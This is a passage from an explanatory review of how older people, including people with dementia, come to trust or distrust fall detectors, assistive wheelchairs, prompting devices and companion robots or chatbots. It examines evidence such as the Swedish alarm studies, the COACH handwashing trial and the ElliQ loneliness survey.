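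If the woman always wears the detector, she will have an undetected fall only once in 20 years, so her daughter can reasonably take the absence of an alarm to mean that she hasn't fallen. If she wears it 60% of the time and is equally likely to fall without it, 43% of her falls will set off no alarm. Svärdh and colleagues report that the Swedish alarms did not notify staff when someone stopped wearing them, and that routine voice checks could not show whether the user was wearing the alarm. A mother who undertrusts her detector and stops wearing it can therefore lead her daughter to overtrust it.

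### Distrust with good grounds

Someone who stops believing a detector after a year of weekly false alarms has judged it correctly, and needs a better detector rather than reassurance. The woman on the pavement may have made a calibration error, if her pendant did work from the street. She could have found out by pressing it there once on an ordinary day. Some of the Swedish staff tested alarms this way when they installed them, trying them in the backyard and the basement.

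A bad experience with one device can also make people distrust others. *Towards Designing for (Dis)Trust in Technologies for Aging* (Risvy, Theodoratos and Pradhan, 2026) reviewed 59 studies in which older people talked about trusting or distrusting technology. In one study, a man with cognitive impairment gave up mobile phones for a while after his GPS phone failed during a walk. He started using one again when his partner introduced a new phone that proved reliable. He had good reason to distrust the phone that failed, but not every phone. Across the studies, good experiences tended to build trust in the same brand or type of device, whereas distrust from bad experiences carried over to unrelated technology. A fall detector that gives false alarms could therefore discourage its owner from using a reliable medication reminder.

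Some distrust has nothing to do with accuracy. One older person in the review rejected a mobile phone from the family because her daughter would use it to keep checking on her. A more reliable phone would only have made the checking easier. Risvy and colleagues call this boundary setting, in which people use distrust to limit technology's reach into their independence and relationships. People who distrusted a system for this reason more often refused it outright, while those who couldn't tell where their information went tended to keep using it without fully depending on it. The review is interpretive, and Risvy and colleagues don't claim that the pattern holds generally. But if they are right, a clearer explanation of what a sensor records might persuade a hesitant user but not someone who objects to her daughter receiving the alerts. She might accept the same sensor if the alerts went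 to a nurse.

Felber, Tian and colleagues (2023) give a wider list of objections from 156 papers in *Mapping ethical issues in the use of smart home health technologies*. Privacy was the most common ethical topic, but older people often worried less about it than about cost and ease of use. Many would give up some privacy to stay safely at home, though cameras bothered them more. Cost is a good reason to refuse even a device that works perfectly, since the same money might pay for a grab rail or a few hours of help.

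The evidence on stigma is mixed. *Patient and Carer-Related Facilitators and Barriers to the Adoption of Assistive Technologies* found it to be a barrier in ten studies, mostly for wearables, whereas very few of the people interviewed for *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* mentioned it. The interviews may understate stigma because people can be reluctant to admit that they feel embarrassed. One Swedish woman who sometimes took her alarm off before meeting friends called herself silly and childish for doing so. An ordinary smartwatch avoids the look of what a participant in *An Accessible Multifunctional System to Support Safe and Independent Aging in Place* called "an old lady medallion". However, Swedish staff said that newer, darker alarm buttons looked so much like watches that people fiddled with them and set them off.

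Fear of losing one's home is harder to dismiss. In Fleming and Brayne's study, 5 of the 14 people not already in care who had a long lie moved into long-term care within a year. A woman who hides her falls may be right that her family would act on them. A log of 53 alarms a year could make matters worse if her daughter mistakes them for 53 falls. But long lies were also associated with more hospital admissions for falls, so keeping quiet may lead to the move she fears. The study can't show whether it does, because a serious injury could cause both the long lie and the admission.

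### Cancelling, confirming and answering

The usual remedy for false alarms is to let the wearer cancel them. The watch that Yasmin and colleagues tested shows the question "Did you fall?" and, if the wearer answers yes, asks whether they need help. It doesn't announce that help is coming until the wearer answers yes again, which an unconscious person can't do. A household alarm should instead call for help after a short delay unless the wearer cancels.

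If the woman with one false alarm a week cancelled nine out of ten of them, real falls would make up 15% of the alarms reaching the call centre, up from 1.8%. She would still have 52 interruptions a year, so the delay would help the call centre more than it helped her. Cancelling could also become a habit, or a way to avoid hospital. If she cancelled one real alarm in five, a detector that catches 95% of falls would report only 76%. The smartwatch trial, with three days of use per person, was too short to show how often people cancel real alarms.

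Talking to the wearer lets whoever answers the alarm judge what has happened, and it saves relatives many unnecessary trips. It fails when either person can't hear the other. The Swedish interviewees described receivers that were too far from the user for a conversation. Whoever answers must then treat silence as a possible emergency, although some silent calls will come from people who are safe but out of earshot, for example in the garden.

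Making a fall detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but misses more falls, as in the simulator experiments. When Yasmin and colleagues retrained their detector on all the data they had collected, most of it from ordinary movement, 99% of the falls it reported were real, but it found only 54% of falls. The version they chose for further trials found 93%. A sensitive setting suits someone who falls every month better than someone who falls once a year, because a larger share of the alarms will be real. Alarm buttons need adjusting too. One Swedish user set hers off whenever she bumped it, until she told staff they had to change it.

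The best evidence for having a person answer calls is that only one or two of Fleming and Brayne's 28 callers had a long lie. Some Swedish users wanted local staff to take the calls, because those staff would know the caller and what to do. A service could also address the fear of hospital by explaining beforehand what happens after a call. According to a review cited in *The Biomechanics of Healthy Older Adults Rising from the Floor Independently*, between 11% and 56% of older people who called an ambulance after a fall needed neither hospital nor further referral. Some of them only needed lifting. Many other callers did need hospital or a referral, so a service can't honestly promise that nobody will be taken to hospital.

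People who answer alarms can also give up on them. A home-care worker told Svärdh and colleagues about clients with cognitive limitations who pressed the button perhaps more than 100 times a day, sometimes while staff were in the room. Another described colleagues who turned the alarm round to hide the button under the client's wrist, which left her wearing an alarm she could not use to call for help. Svärdh and colleagues want municipalities to consider cognition when prescribing these devices and to review the choice as a person's needs change.

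## Wheelchairs, prompting devices and robots for people with dementia

People normally adjust how much they rely on a device by noticing its errors, remembering them and comparing them with their own mistakes. Dementia can interfere with all three. A person with dementia may not notice that a prompt was wrong, may forget the error by the next morning, or may believe their judgement is as good as it was ten years ago.

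His behaviour can still match the device's reliability well or badly. If he follows right prompts more often than wrong ones, he is telling them apart, even if he couldn't say how reliable the device is. With some devices, such as a wheelchair that stops automatically before hitting a wall, he has to rely on the sensors whether he trusts them or not. The people who gave him the chair then have to judge whether its sensors are good enough.

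### Wheelchairs that stop before a collision

Many care homes do not let residents with cognitive impairment drive powered wheelchairs, for fear of collisions. Residents too weak to propel a manual wheelchair then depend on staff to get around. Viswanathan, Little and colleagues (2011), in *Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance Help (NOAH) for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, tested a powered chair that might make driving safe enough for them. A camera on the front measured the distance to nearby objects. If one came too close, the chair stopped and blocked any movement towards it, but the driver could still steer in other directions with the joystick. The system also tracked the chair's position on a map and gave spoken directions when it estimated that the driver needed them, but it never steered the chair itself.

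Six care-home residents aged 66 to 97 each drove a wheelchair through a maze of foam boards 16 times, eight times with the system on and eight with it off. Half of them started with it on. The wheelchair moved at no more than 0.25 metres per second, and a researcher followed closely. The table shows average collisions per run and what the residents said about collision avoidance.

| Resident | System off | System on | Felt a need for collision avoidance |
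|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 97 | 8.00 | 1.38 | Could not answer, but feared collisions |
| Woman, 80 | 3.13 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Man, 71 | 1.13 | 0 | Yes |
| Woman, 91 | 0.50 | 0.13 | No |
| Woman, 86 | 0.25 | 0.13 | No |
| Man, 66 | 0.13 | 0 | No |

Total collisions fell from about 105 to about 15, and the two women at the top of the table had 89 of the 105. The residents who wanted collision avoidance were also the ones who kept hitting things, so the group seems to have judged its own driving rather well. With six people, this could be chance, and foam walls may have worried some of them less than real ones would.

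The 91-year-old woman seldom hit anything, but she had trouble finding her way. Without the system, she travelled 18.9 metres on average to reach a goal 11.3 metres away, and often asked where she was going. With the spoken directions, she averaged 11.9 metres. When the researchers asked about a chair that would drive itself, she replied, "I want to be in control!" She could safely control the joystick as long as she had help with the route.

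The chair's stops confused some residents and sometimes made the drive longer. The 66-year-old man complained, "it's not going where I'm telling it to go". When a chair stops correctly to avoid a wall, it feels to the driver much like a broken joystick. The 86-year-old woman appreciated being told why the chair had stopped, but in this trial the chair itself gave no guidance on how to get round an obstacle.

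How, Wang and Mihailidis (2013), in *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments*, tested a wheelchair that stopped for obstacles and suggested which way to turn. After being blocked for about two seconds, it played a message such as "try turning left" and repeated it every five seconds. In tests without residents, the chair stopped for all 100 obstacles and never stopped when there was no obstacle. Five residents then enrolled in a trial, but only two, aged 62 and 69, finished. The 69-year-old made one of ten right turns without a collision when the system was off, and all ten when it was on. Both residents had fewer collisions with the system, but both had driven the course without it first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

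The chair still hit things with the system on. Its camera did not cover the sides, the rear or anything within about half a metre. A driver who has watched the chair stop for every wall in front of her has some reason to expect it to stop for a wall beside her. The 62-year-old, who had moderate cognitive impairment, was "very satisfied" with its safety, the highest possible rating. The two residents followed 76.5% and 56.4% of the correct spoken prompts, and the one who followed the smaller share took longer to finish the course when the system was first on.

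A chair that steers round obstacles avoids some of these halts. How and colleagues summarise a trial of one such chair, which blended its own steering with the driver's, in 18 mostly older adults with physical or cognitive disabilities. All of them completed a household course with shared steering, but some could not when the chair only prevented collisions. Shared steering was also generally more efficient, except for people with high cognitive ability, who may have resisted it.

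Users can disobey spoken directions, but not a blocked joystick, and some of the directions in the maze trial were wrong. The system's estimate of the chair's position drifted, so most errors came near the end of a run. When a direction seemed to lead the 97-year-old woman into an obstacle that the camera couldn't see, she said "no sense!" and rightly refused. She had poor sight and a score of 15 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination. The 66-year-old man followed directions when he was unsure of the way and ignored wrong ones when he was confident. The 91-year-old followed prompts readily, and Viswanathan and colleagues note that she relied on carers' instructions all day. Her score of 25 was the highest in the group, so someone who is used to following instructions may follow wrong ones even if she scores well on the test.

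### A handwashing prompter

COACH is a device that talks people with dementia through washing their hands. A camera above the sink tracks the hands and the towel. Software uses their positions to estimate how likely it is that the person has reached each stage of the task. It also uses the person's reactions to estimate how responsive they are and how severe their dementia is. A lookup table then gives the best action for that combination of probabilities. COACH can wait, give a simple spoken prompt, give a more specific one, add a video demonstration or call the carer. Engineers call this method a partially observable Markov decision process, because the software has to choose an action without knowing the true situation. The maze wheelchair used the same method to choose its spoken directions.

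*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial of the device with six care-home residents, who washed their hands once each weekday for eight weeks. They had a carer's usual help for two weeks and COACH for the next two, then repeated both phases. While COACH was on, the carer watched from the hallway and stepped in only if the device called her or she saw a need. The table shows how often she had to intervene per wash.

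| Resident | Without COACH | With COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Man, 81 | 4.10 | 1.33 |
| Woman, 89 | 2.05 | 1.94 |
| Woman, 92 | 1.95 | 0 |
| Woman, 87 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Woman, 73 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Woman, 88, severe dementia | 15.19 | 15.56 |

Among the five people with moderate dementia, interventions fell by about 60%. The 81-year-old man and the 92-year-old woman accounted for over nine tenths of that fall. Two of the others had hardly needed help to begin with. The 89-year-old regularly left out the soap and ignored the device's prompts to use it, though she understood them. She would answer, "No thank you, I don't want to," and used soap only when a human carer asked.

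COACH, a prompting device for people with dementia, gave 152 prompts when the user didn't need help and 147 when they did. Mihailidis and colleagues count 78% of its actions as correct, but three quarters of those were times when it rightly gave no prompt.

Residents mostly ignored these poor-quality prompts. They completed the step after 20% of correct prompts and reacted to 11% of wrong ones. The second figure includes failed attempts, so residents may have distinguished correct prompts from wrong ones somewhat better than the difference between the two rates suggests. Excluding the woman with severe dementia, who responded to only 5 of her 73 correct prompts, the success rate for correct prompts was 34%.

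The improvement can't all have come from people following prompts. The five people with moderate dementia completed about 46 more steps without the carer's help over the four weeks with COACH than over the four weeks without it, but only 25 steps in response to a prompt. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that the device may also have helped by waiting longer than most carers would, since people sometimes carried on by themselves after a pause. If so, part of the benefit came from leaving people alone for a few more seconds, which doesn't require them to trust the device.

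Although the response rate was low, wrong prompts irritated and confused people, who were then less likely to finish the task even if the next prompt was correct. The 87-year-old, who washed her hands perfectly well, would ask what she had done and then tell the device to shut up. People who obeyed a wrong prompt, for instance by putting soap on clean hands, had to go back several steps and usually needed the carer to finish. This happened especially to the 81-year-old man because he responded readily to prompts, which was also why COACH was useful to him and helped him more than most.

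Missed prompts caused less frustration, but the person usually got stuck, and COACH often called the carer. This call was a better outcome for a resident with a carer in the hallway than it would be for someone living alone.

A safeguard caused 59 of COACH's 152 wrong prompts. Its designers made the system's confidence that someone had finished fade after several seconds, in case that conclusion was wrong. COACH would then tell someone who dried her hands slowly to use the soap. If COACH had not given these 59 prompts, 61% of its prompts would have been correct. Mihailidis and colleagues planned to end the guidance once the system's confidence that the hands were clean and dry was high enough.

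### Few direct measurements of trust

None of these trials was designed to measure trust, and few trials are. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (Gul, Turner and Fuentes, 2025) reviewed studies from 2013 to 2024 of older adults' trust in robots that help mainly through social interaction. Most took place in laboratories and used questionnaires or interviews, and many included only healthy older people.

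One exception is *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India*, in which 11 people with dementia and 11 carers answered a questionnaire that covered trust in three conversational systems. Average ratings did not reliably differ between the systems. The carers answered partly by imagining the technology in their own homes or workplaces, so their answers can't substitute for those of the people they care for.

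Ratings from people with cognitive impairment are also hard to interpret. How and colleagues accepted their two residents' safety ratings because these rose as collisions fell. But the researchers had also demonstrated the safety system before every run, which alone could have raised the ratings. Records of which prompts a person followed are probably more informative, as long as somebody also records which prompts were right. COACH's log covers only 299 prompts and six people, but it is better evidence about reliance in dementia than most questionnaires could provide. Research on COACH's task is also scarce. *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities*, a systematic review, found only three articles on handwashing by people with dementia.

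### Showing a robot's limits in the first sessions

At present, most people learn what a robot can't do by seeing it fail. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) proposes "capability onboarding", in which new users would encounter the robot's limits in structured first sessions before using it unsupervised. People who expect too much would see the conditions in which it fails, and people who expect too little would see what it can do. The paper applies the same idea to a robot that hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient, who could choose to see a demonstration if she overestimated the danger. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues have not tested the proposal.

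Seeing a robot fail lowers people's trust in it but may not change their behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* (2025) describes an experiment in which older adults trusted a robot much less after it made an error with medication, however warmly it behaved. Pagliarani and colleagues cite a study in which people obeyed irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it as less reliable. So a session that changes someone's opinion of a robot could leave them just as obedient, even if their memory is excellent.

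Training must have a lasting effect to help a person with dementia, but she may not need to remember the sessions, since skills learned by repetition can outlast any memory of practising them. In *Evaluation of the feasibility of an error-minimized approach to powered wheelchair skills*, Smith, Miller and colleagues (2023) trained 25 older adults with cognitive impairment to drive powered wheelchairs. All learned the necessary skills with minor errors, some in only six sessions.

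That is encouraging, but the learner practises driving constantly. She would rarely need to know that the chair can't see behind her, and she would have to recall it at the right moment. The training in this trial also took the opposite approach to onboarding. A trainer could share control of the chair so that the learner made few mistakes, on the theory that this suits people with cognitive impairment better. Onboarding would have her watch the chair fail, which might leave her afraid of it if she remembers the scene but not its point. We can't tell from the trial which approach is better, because it compared learning to drive with and without shared control.

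A single first session is therefore unlikely to be enough. How and colleagues demonstrated their chair before every run, which seems more realistic for someone who won't remember yesterday's demonstration. Even so, the 62-year-old ignored almost half of the correct prompts. An explanation given when it is needed, such as "stopped, wall on the left", relies even less on her memory.

The sessions may help a daughter or carer who attends them more than they help the person with dementia. She will remember that the chair can't detect what is behind it. She can also see what the person does when the chair fails, which she would otherwise discover only in an accident.

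### Limits, reassessment and supported decisions

Limits built into a device work without the user having to remember anything. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend rounded shapes, light moving parts and soft materials, which reduce the harm from a collision even when the robot's sensors or software fail. A speed cap works in a similar way. But such limits can also restrict people who could safely do more. Both men in the maze trial wanted to drive faster, and neither hit anything with the system on. Pagliarani and colleagues add that a robot which only avoids contact may stop or withdraw so often that it is no longer useful. Built-in limits also do little about bad advice, because designers can block only the wrong instructions they foresee, such as a prompt to use soap after the hands are dry.

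A limit that suits a person with dementia may no longer suit them two months later. Over the eight weeks of the COACH trial, the woman with severe dementia declined from 5 to 3 points on the Mini-Mental State Examination. She completed a step after 5 of 33 correct prompts in her first two weeks with the device, and after none of 40 in the last two weeks. The carer's interventions rose from 10.6 to 20.6 per wash.

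An annual review would have come far too late for her, but the device's records could have triggered an earlier one. If she had still been responding to 15% of correct prompts, the chance of her ignoring 20 in a row would have been about 4%, assuming independent responses. At roughly four correct prompts a day, 20 prompts would have taken one working week. The device's records aren't enough on their own, however, because a faulty device might record wrong prompts as correct, making it look as if the user had declined.

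Test scores are a poor substitute for watching the person use the device. The 81-year-old man had the highest score in the COACH trial but completed the fewest steps of anyone with moderate dementia. Scores can also vary considerably; the 73-year-old's rose by six points in eight weeks. People also have bad days, and both of How and colleagues' drivers had one run with far more collisions than their others. The researchers suggest several levels of assistance that staff could match to the driver's abilities, but an assessment on a good day could set the level too low.

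Someone also has to decide whether the person should have the device at all. In the handwashing and wheelchair trials, substitute decision makers gave written consent for the participants. In a supported decision, the person still decides, but someone helps her understand the choice. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) call this "positive autonomy" in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*. They interviewed 23 people (residents, carers, therapists, relatives and bystanders) about a planned robot that would fetch nursing-home residents for therapy and walk with them. Everyone agreed that the robot could encourage a resident to go but had to accept a refusal. Residents also wanted to choose which of its services to use.

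The agreement did not extend to the walk back. Some residents wanted to return alone, while a carer argued that some of them can't judge the danger and that safety should come first. A supporter could discuss this with the resident before the robot arrives, perhaps agreeing that she walks back alone on her own corridor but not by the stairs. This discussion is most useful early in dementia, while she can still weigh the options, and they will need to revisit the decision as her walking and memory change. Someone else still has to watch for wrong prompts at the sink, which the discussion doesn't help her spot, and for dangers that nobody foresaw.

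### What a second monitor costs

The carers and therapists whom Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed wanted the robot to alert them if it couldn't find a resident, or if a resident felt unwell or refused therapy, so that they could step in. They also wanted reports on residents' condition before and after therapy.

One resident was convinced that conversations with the robot would remain confidential. If the robot passed on what residents said about their health, that belief would be overtrust, and the people who were supposed to guard against overtrust would have caused it. Zhong and Schmiedel warn that residents could come to feel watched by staff through the robot. Residents can also lose independence, since a woman who knows that every refusal brings a nurse to her door may stop refusing.

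How intrusive monitoring is depends largely on what the monitor receives. A robot can send an alert that a resident has stopped halfway down the corridor without sending a record of her conversation, and it can tell her that it is calling someone. A second monitor can also give people freedom they would not otherwise have. The 86-year-old in the maze trial would not have been driving without the safeguards on the wheelchair and a member of staff nearby, and she said she would use the chair to go to all the places she couldn't reach on her own. Monitoring is also less intrusive when the carer can wait in the hallway instead of standing at the sink.

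The person monitoring the device may become complacent too, and this objection is harder to answer. People check automation less when other work competes for their attention, and COACH is meant to free carers for other work. In its trial, however, the carer was hired for the study and stayed just outside the door. Relatives may also believe the device over the user. When Wang and colleagues showed people a robot that contradicted its user's memory of a medication time, most chose the robot's version, perhaps because accepting it took less effort. Those viewers were imagining themselves as the user, but a daughter who has to choose between her mother's word and a device's log may well do the same. Felber and colleagues found that others often expect carers to understand the technology, whether or not they do.

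An inattentive monitor is still better than none if nothing else changes. Suppose a device makes 100 errors a year, its user catches none of them and her daughter catches 30. Seventy errors get through instead of 100. But if the daughter's oversight reassures the family enough to let the device do 50% more, it will make 150 errors, and 105 will get through if she still catches 30% of them. She would have to catch 50, a third of them, to bring the total back to 100.

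Carers may catch more faults by watching closely for short periods than by half-watching all the time, since people whose only task is to watch a machine catch almost all of its failures. A carer who watched one whole handwash a week would probably have noticed within a month that the device prompted for soap during drying, because it did so about once every two washes. She would be much less likely to see a fault that occurs once a month.

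## Companion robots and chatbots for lonely people

Mistakes by a companion (a robot or chatbot whose main job is to keep someone company) are much harder to spot than those of a handwashing aid. A carer can see when the aid prompts for soap at the wrong moment, but most small talk has no right answer. Trusting a companion too much can still harm users, who may follow bad advice, buy something because the companion recommended it, or believe they are writing to a real person.

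People often confuse three claims about loneliness: that lonely people use companion robots and chatbots more than others do, that these companions make them less lonely, and that loneliness makes people trust a machine more than its performance warrants. Each could be true without the others. For example, a widow might talk to a chatbot every night because she is lonely, feel just as lonely a year later, and still know not to rely on it for advice about her heart medication.

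### Does loneliness make machines seem human?

The usual explanation of why loneliness might increase trust in a machine begins with anthropomorphism, or attributing human qualities to it. *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008) proposed that people who lack human company try to make up for it with pets, gadgets or God. In the first of its three studies, chronically lonely people attributed more human qualities to gadgets. In the third, according to the Chicago Maroon, Harvard students watched film clips meant to make them feel lonely, frightened or neither, then chose three of 14 traits to describe a pet. Students shown the loneliness clip were more likely to choose traits such as thoughtfulness and sympathy. Fear had no such effect, so a bad mood alone doesn't explain the result.

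Attempts to replicate the link between loneliness and anthropomorphism have had mixed results. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* confirmed the link in 178 people, and found that reminding people of a close, supportive relationship made them anthropomorphise less. But Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, found little or no support for it among 885 Americans recruited online. Chambers (2024), in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, a recommendation written after peer review, calls this result a non-replication.

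The larger study deserves more weight. If the true correlation were 0.1, so that loneliness accounted for 1% of the variation in anthropomorphism, a study of 885 people would detect it about 85% of the time and a study of 178 people only about a quarter of the time. Any link on these questionnaires is therefore probably tiny. The questionnaires themselves may partly explain this. *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter #750* mentions that answers clustered at the bottom of the scale, and if almost nobody credits a gadget with feelings, lonely people's scores can't differ much from anyone else's.

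*Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* further complicates the theory. Among 217 adults, lonelier people reported more anthropomorphism in their present lives, but people with more social ties had higher overall anthropomorphism scores.

In *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, Zou and Huang (2026) showed 372 Chinese adults aged 65 and over short videos in which AI-generated characters spoke like family members, a style that some accounts use to sell products. Lonelier viewers felt more strongly that the character was socially present and empathised with it more, and both responses were associated with a greater intention to buy. Everyone saw the same videos and answered one questionnaire, so the survey can't show that loneliness caused these responses. An intention to buy also isn't overtrust unless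 the product is bad.

### Who turns to a companion

There is reasonable evidence that lonely people use companions more, but it comes mostly from adults in general rather than older adults specifically. In a study covered by PsyPost, Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found that people who felt less socially connected later used social chatbots more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises research on young adult students who used a chatbot. Of these students, 90% were lonely, a much higher share than in comparable student populations.

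*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used conversational AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, and that the difference was larger among people with few human connections. The conversations may have helped them, or the loneliest people may never have tried the technology. Among users, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. The survey was done at a single point in time, so it can't show whether dependence leads to loneliness or the reverse.

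*Designing with Tensions* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people aged 50 to 77 who already used chatbots such as ChatGPT to express their feelings. Two thirds of them lived with family. Some wrote to the chatbot around midnight because their friends were asleep. One woman didn't want her son to think she was nagging, and a man of 75 said that older people want to save face. The participants often felt unable to talk to the people around them about what was troubling them. For the same reason, relatives may never hear about a chatbot's bad advice, even if they live in the same house.

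### ElliQ and the 95% figure

ElliQ, a tabletop robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is the best-known companion designed for older people. It looks like a small lamp without a face, and it swivels and lights up during conversation. Unlike most voice assistants, it starts conversations itself. Its software uses a camera, a microphone and the user's past behaviour to decide when to speak and what to suggest, according to *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), a paper written jointly with the company. ElliQ might propose a game, a relaxation exercise or a video call, or remind the user about her health. In AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, a 63-year-old user says that ElliQ asks each morning how she slept and remembers her cat's name.

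Several unprompted conversations a day do not suit everyone. Broadbent and colleagues report that they surprised or annoyed some users. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people found the robot intrusive or patronising.

The New York State Office for the Aging was one of 15 programmes that provided ElliQ free to older people. The office reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among 107 people who had owned the robot for at least 30 days. *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* (Small, February 2026) still repeated the figure.

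The figure is probably the share of people who reported any improvement, although taken literally it means that loneliness almost disappeared. On its blog, ElliQ's maker describes an overlapping survey of 173 users and says that the robot reduced loneliness "for 95.9% of respondents". That measure counts people who feel slightly less lonely the same as people who are no longer lonely.

Broadbent and colleagues give a lower figure for the same survey, with 80% agreeing that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. The gap is probably due to a different cut-off. On quality of life, for example, 74% said that theirs was better or very much better, and the share rises to 90% if "somewhat better" is included.

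The survey also left out many of the people least likely to be satisfied. It covered only users with at least 30 days of use, which excluded anyone who gave up in the first few weeks. Of the 278 people approached, 105 did not respond, and those who did had used the robot on more days than those who didn't. If none of the 105 felt less lonely, the share of users who did drops from 80% to 50%.

A survey of continuing users can make a useless device look effective. Suppose 200 people receive a robot that has no effect, and over the next few months 100 of them become less lonely for other reasons. If 80 of these 100 keep the robot, perhaps because they credit it with the change, and only 20 of the other 100 do, then 80% of the remaining users will be less lonely than before.

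ElliQ itself also presented the questionnaire, so users were telling the robot whether it had been good company. Zou and Huang note that people in early experiments were polite to computers even though they knew they were machines. Some of ElliQ's users may also have given kinder answers out of politeness.

A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems by comparing everyone who received the robot with similar people who did not. Baycrest, a Canadian hospital and research centre for older people, registered such a trial of ElliQ, and the register lists it as completed. But Broadbent and colleagues wrote in 2024 that randomised trials were still needed to show whether the robot works.

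### Trials of similar devices

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) recruited lonely people aged 65 and over who lived alone in and around Tokyo. Half received a small talking robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks, and the other half received nothing. Most of the conversation in the trial, however, came from people. The 68 participants who finished had a mean age of 82. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, scores fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and by 0.6 in the comparison group. The 3.1-point difference was statistically significant but smaller than the 7 points the researchers had treated as meaningful when planning the trial.

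When participants spoke to the robot, trained staff wrote replies, which the robot read aloud. Relatives could also send messages through it. The trial is therefore good evidence that regular messages from attentive people, delivered by a robot, can reduce loneliness for a month. It doesn't show that replies composed by a machine can do the same. The trial also measured participants' trust in people in general, which did not reliably change.

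*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) combined eight randomised trials with 611 participants. Robots, voice assistants and computer programs slightly reduced symptoms of depression. Only three of the trials, with about 200 participants in total, measured loneliness. Their average result favoured the devices, but plausible effects ranged from a very large benefit to a large harm, so these trials cannot establish whether companions reduce loneliness in older people.

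A smart speaker is a simpler kind of companion. Jones, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults*, gave Amazon Echo devices to 34 people over 50 (mean age 77) who lived alone in independent living facilities. For 12 weeks, the participants followed a daily routine of at least half an hour that included greetings, music, riddles, meditation and calls to people they knew. Their average loneliness fell from 1.85 to 1.65 on a scale from 1 to 4. That would be a fall of 4 points on the scale used in the Japanese trial, almost the same as in that trial's robot group.

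Every participant received a device, so it is unclear how much of this drop in loneliness would have happened anyway. Loneliness fell more among people whose device had a screen, but everyone in the same facility received the same type, so differences between the facilities could explain the result. The calls may also have mattered more than the conversations with the speaker. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a man with mild cognitive impairment who video-called his niece and reached her on her combine harvester. He hadn't seen her for a long time, and his face lit up.

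Experiments with adults in general suggest that chatbots alone do little to reduce loneliness. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a 21-day trial with 183 people, found that daily conversations with a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness compared with playing word games. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports an experiment in which texting a random peer every day reduced loneliness over time, but texting a very supportive chatbot did not. Fortune (2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, who felt better about conversations with chatbots but may have ended up lonelier. Folk and Dunn also found that heavier chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, but only on a single question about emotional isolation, not on a broader measure of social connection.

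A companion might still comfort someone briefly. Faces Magazine's *Study Finds More People Are Using AI Chatbots to Ease Loneliness* describes controlled experiments in which people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion than after passive activities such as watching videos. This relief may wear off, so the result is compatible with finding no benefit after three weeks.

### Does loneliness lead to overtrust?

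Very few studies have measured loneliness together with trust in a machine. The most relevant, *Advisors or Algorithms?* (Newman and Schultz, 2026), reports three experiments on services that gave personalised advice through either a human or an AI. Among younger adults, loneliness increased trust in the services with human advisers. Among older adults the pattern reversed, and lonelier people rated the AI service more favourably than the human one. Newman and Schultz suggest that lonely younger people seek out human advisers while lonely older people avoid them.

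If the result holds, loneliness affects which adviser an older person prefers. But preferring an AI to a human may be sensible if the AI gives better advice. The experiments compared how people evaluated the services and didn't test whether they could spot bad advice. The explanation is that lonely people avoid other people, which doesn't require them to see the machine as human.

Loneliness might instead slow learning about whom to trust. In *Age and loneliness relate to reduced trust learning*, 52 older and 62 younger adults played an investment game, with 20 rounds against each of two partners. The older adults trusted their partners less than the younger adults did, unlike in Bailey and Leon's pooled studies. Older age and loneliness were both associated with less learning from the partners' behaviour. If the same is true of machines, a lonely older person might go on trusting a bad companion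 or distrusting a good one.

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Dual Chain-Mediation of GenAI Chatbots on Loneliness*, surveyed 516 adults about chatbot use, trust and loneliness. They propose that chatbot use affects trust, which in turn affects loneliness, the reverse of the usual claim. A single survey cannot establish which comes first.

A proper test of whether loneliness causes overtrust would give lonely and less lonely older people the same mixture of right and wrong suggestions. Suppose the lonely group accepted 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, and the other group accepted 70% and 50%. The lonely group would rely on the companion more, but discrimination, the gap between the two acceptance rates, would be 20 percentage points in both groups. As with age, heavier reliance alone would not prove overtrust. None of the studies described here ran such a test, so the effect remains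 unproven.

Friendliness may not be enough to make people obey a machine. In the medication experiments described earlier, a robot's warm or sociable manner did not protect people's trust after an error or significantly change their choices. But the people in those experiments had only just met the robot. Many early users who had ElliQ at home for six months or more considered it a friend, and they may find it harder to ignore its reminders.

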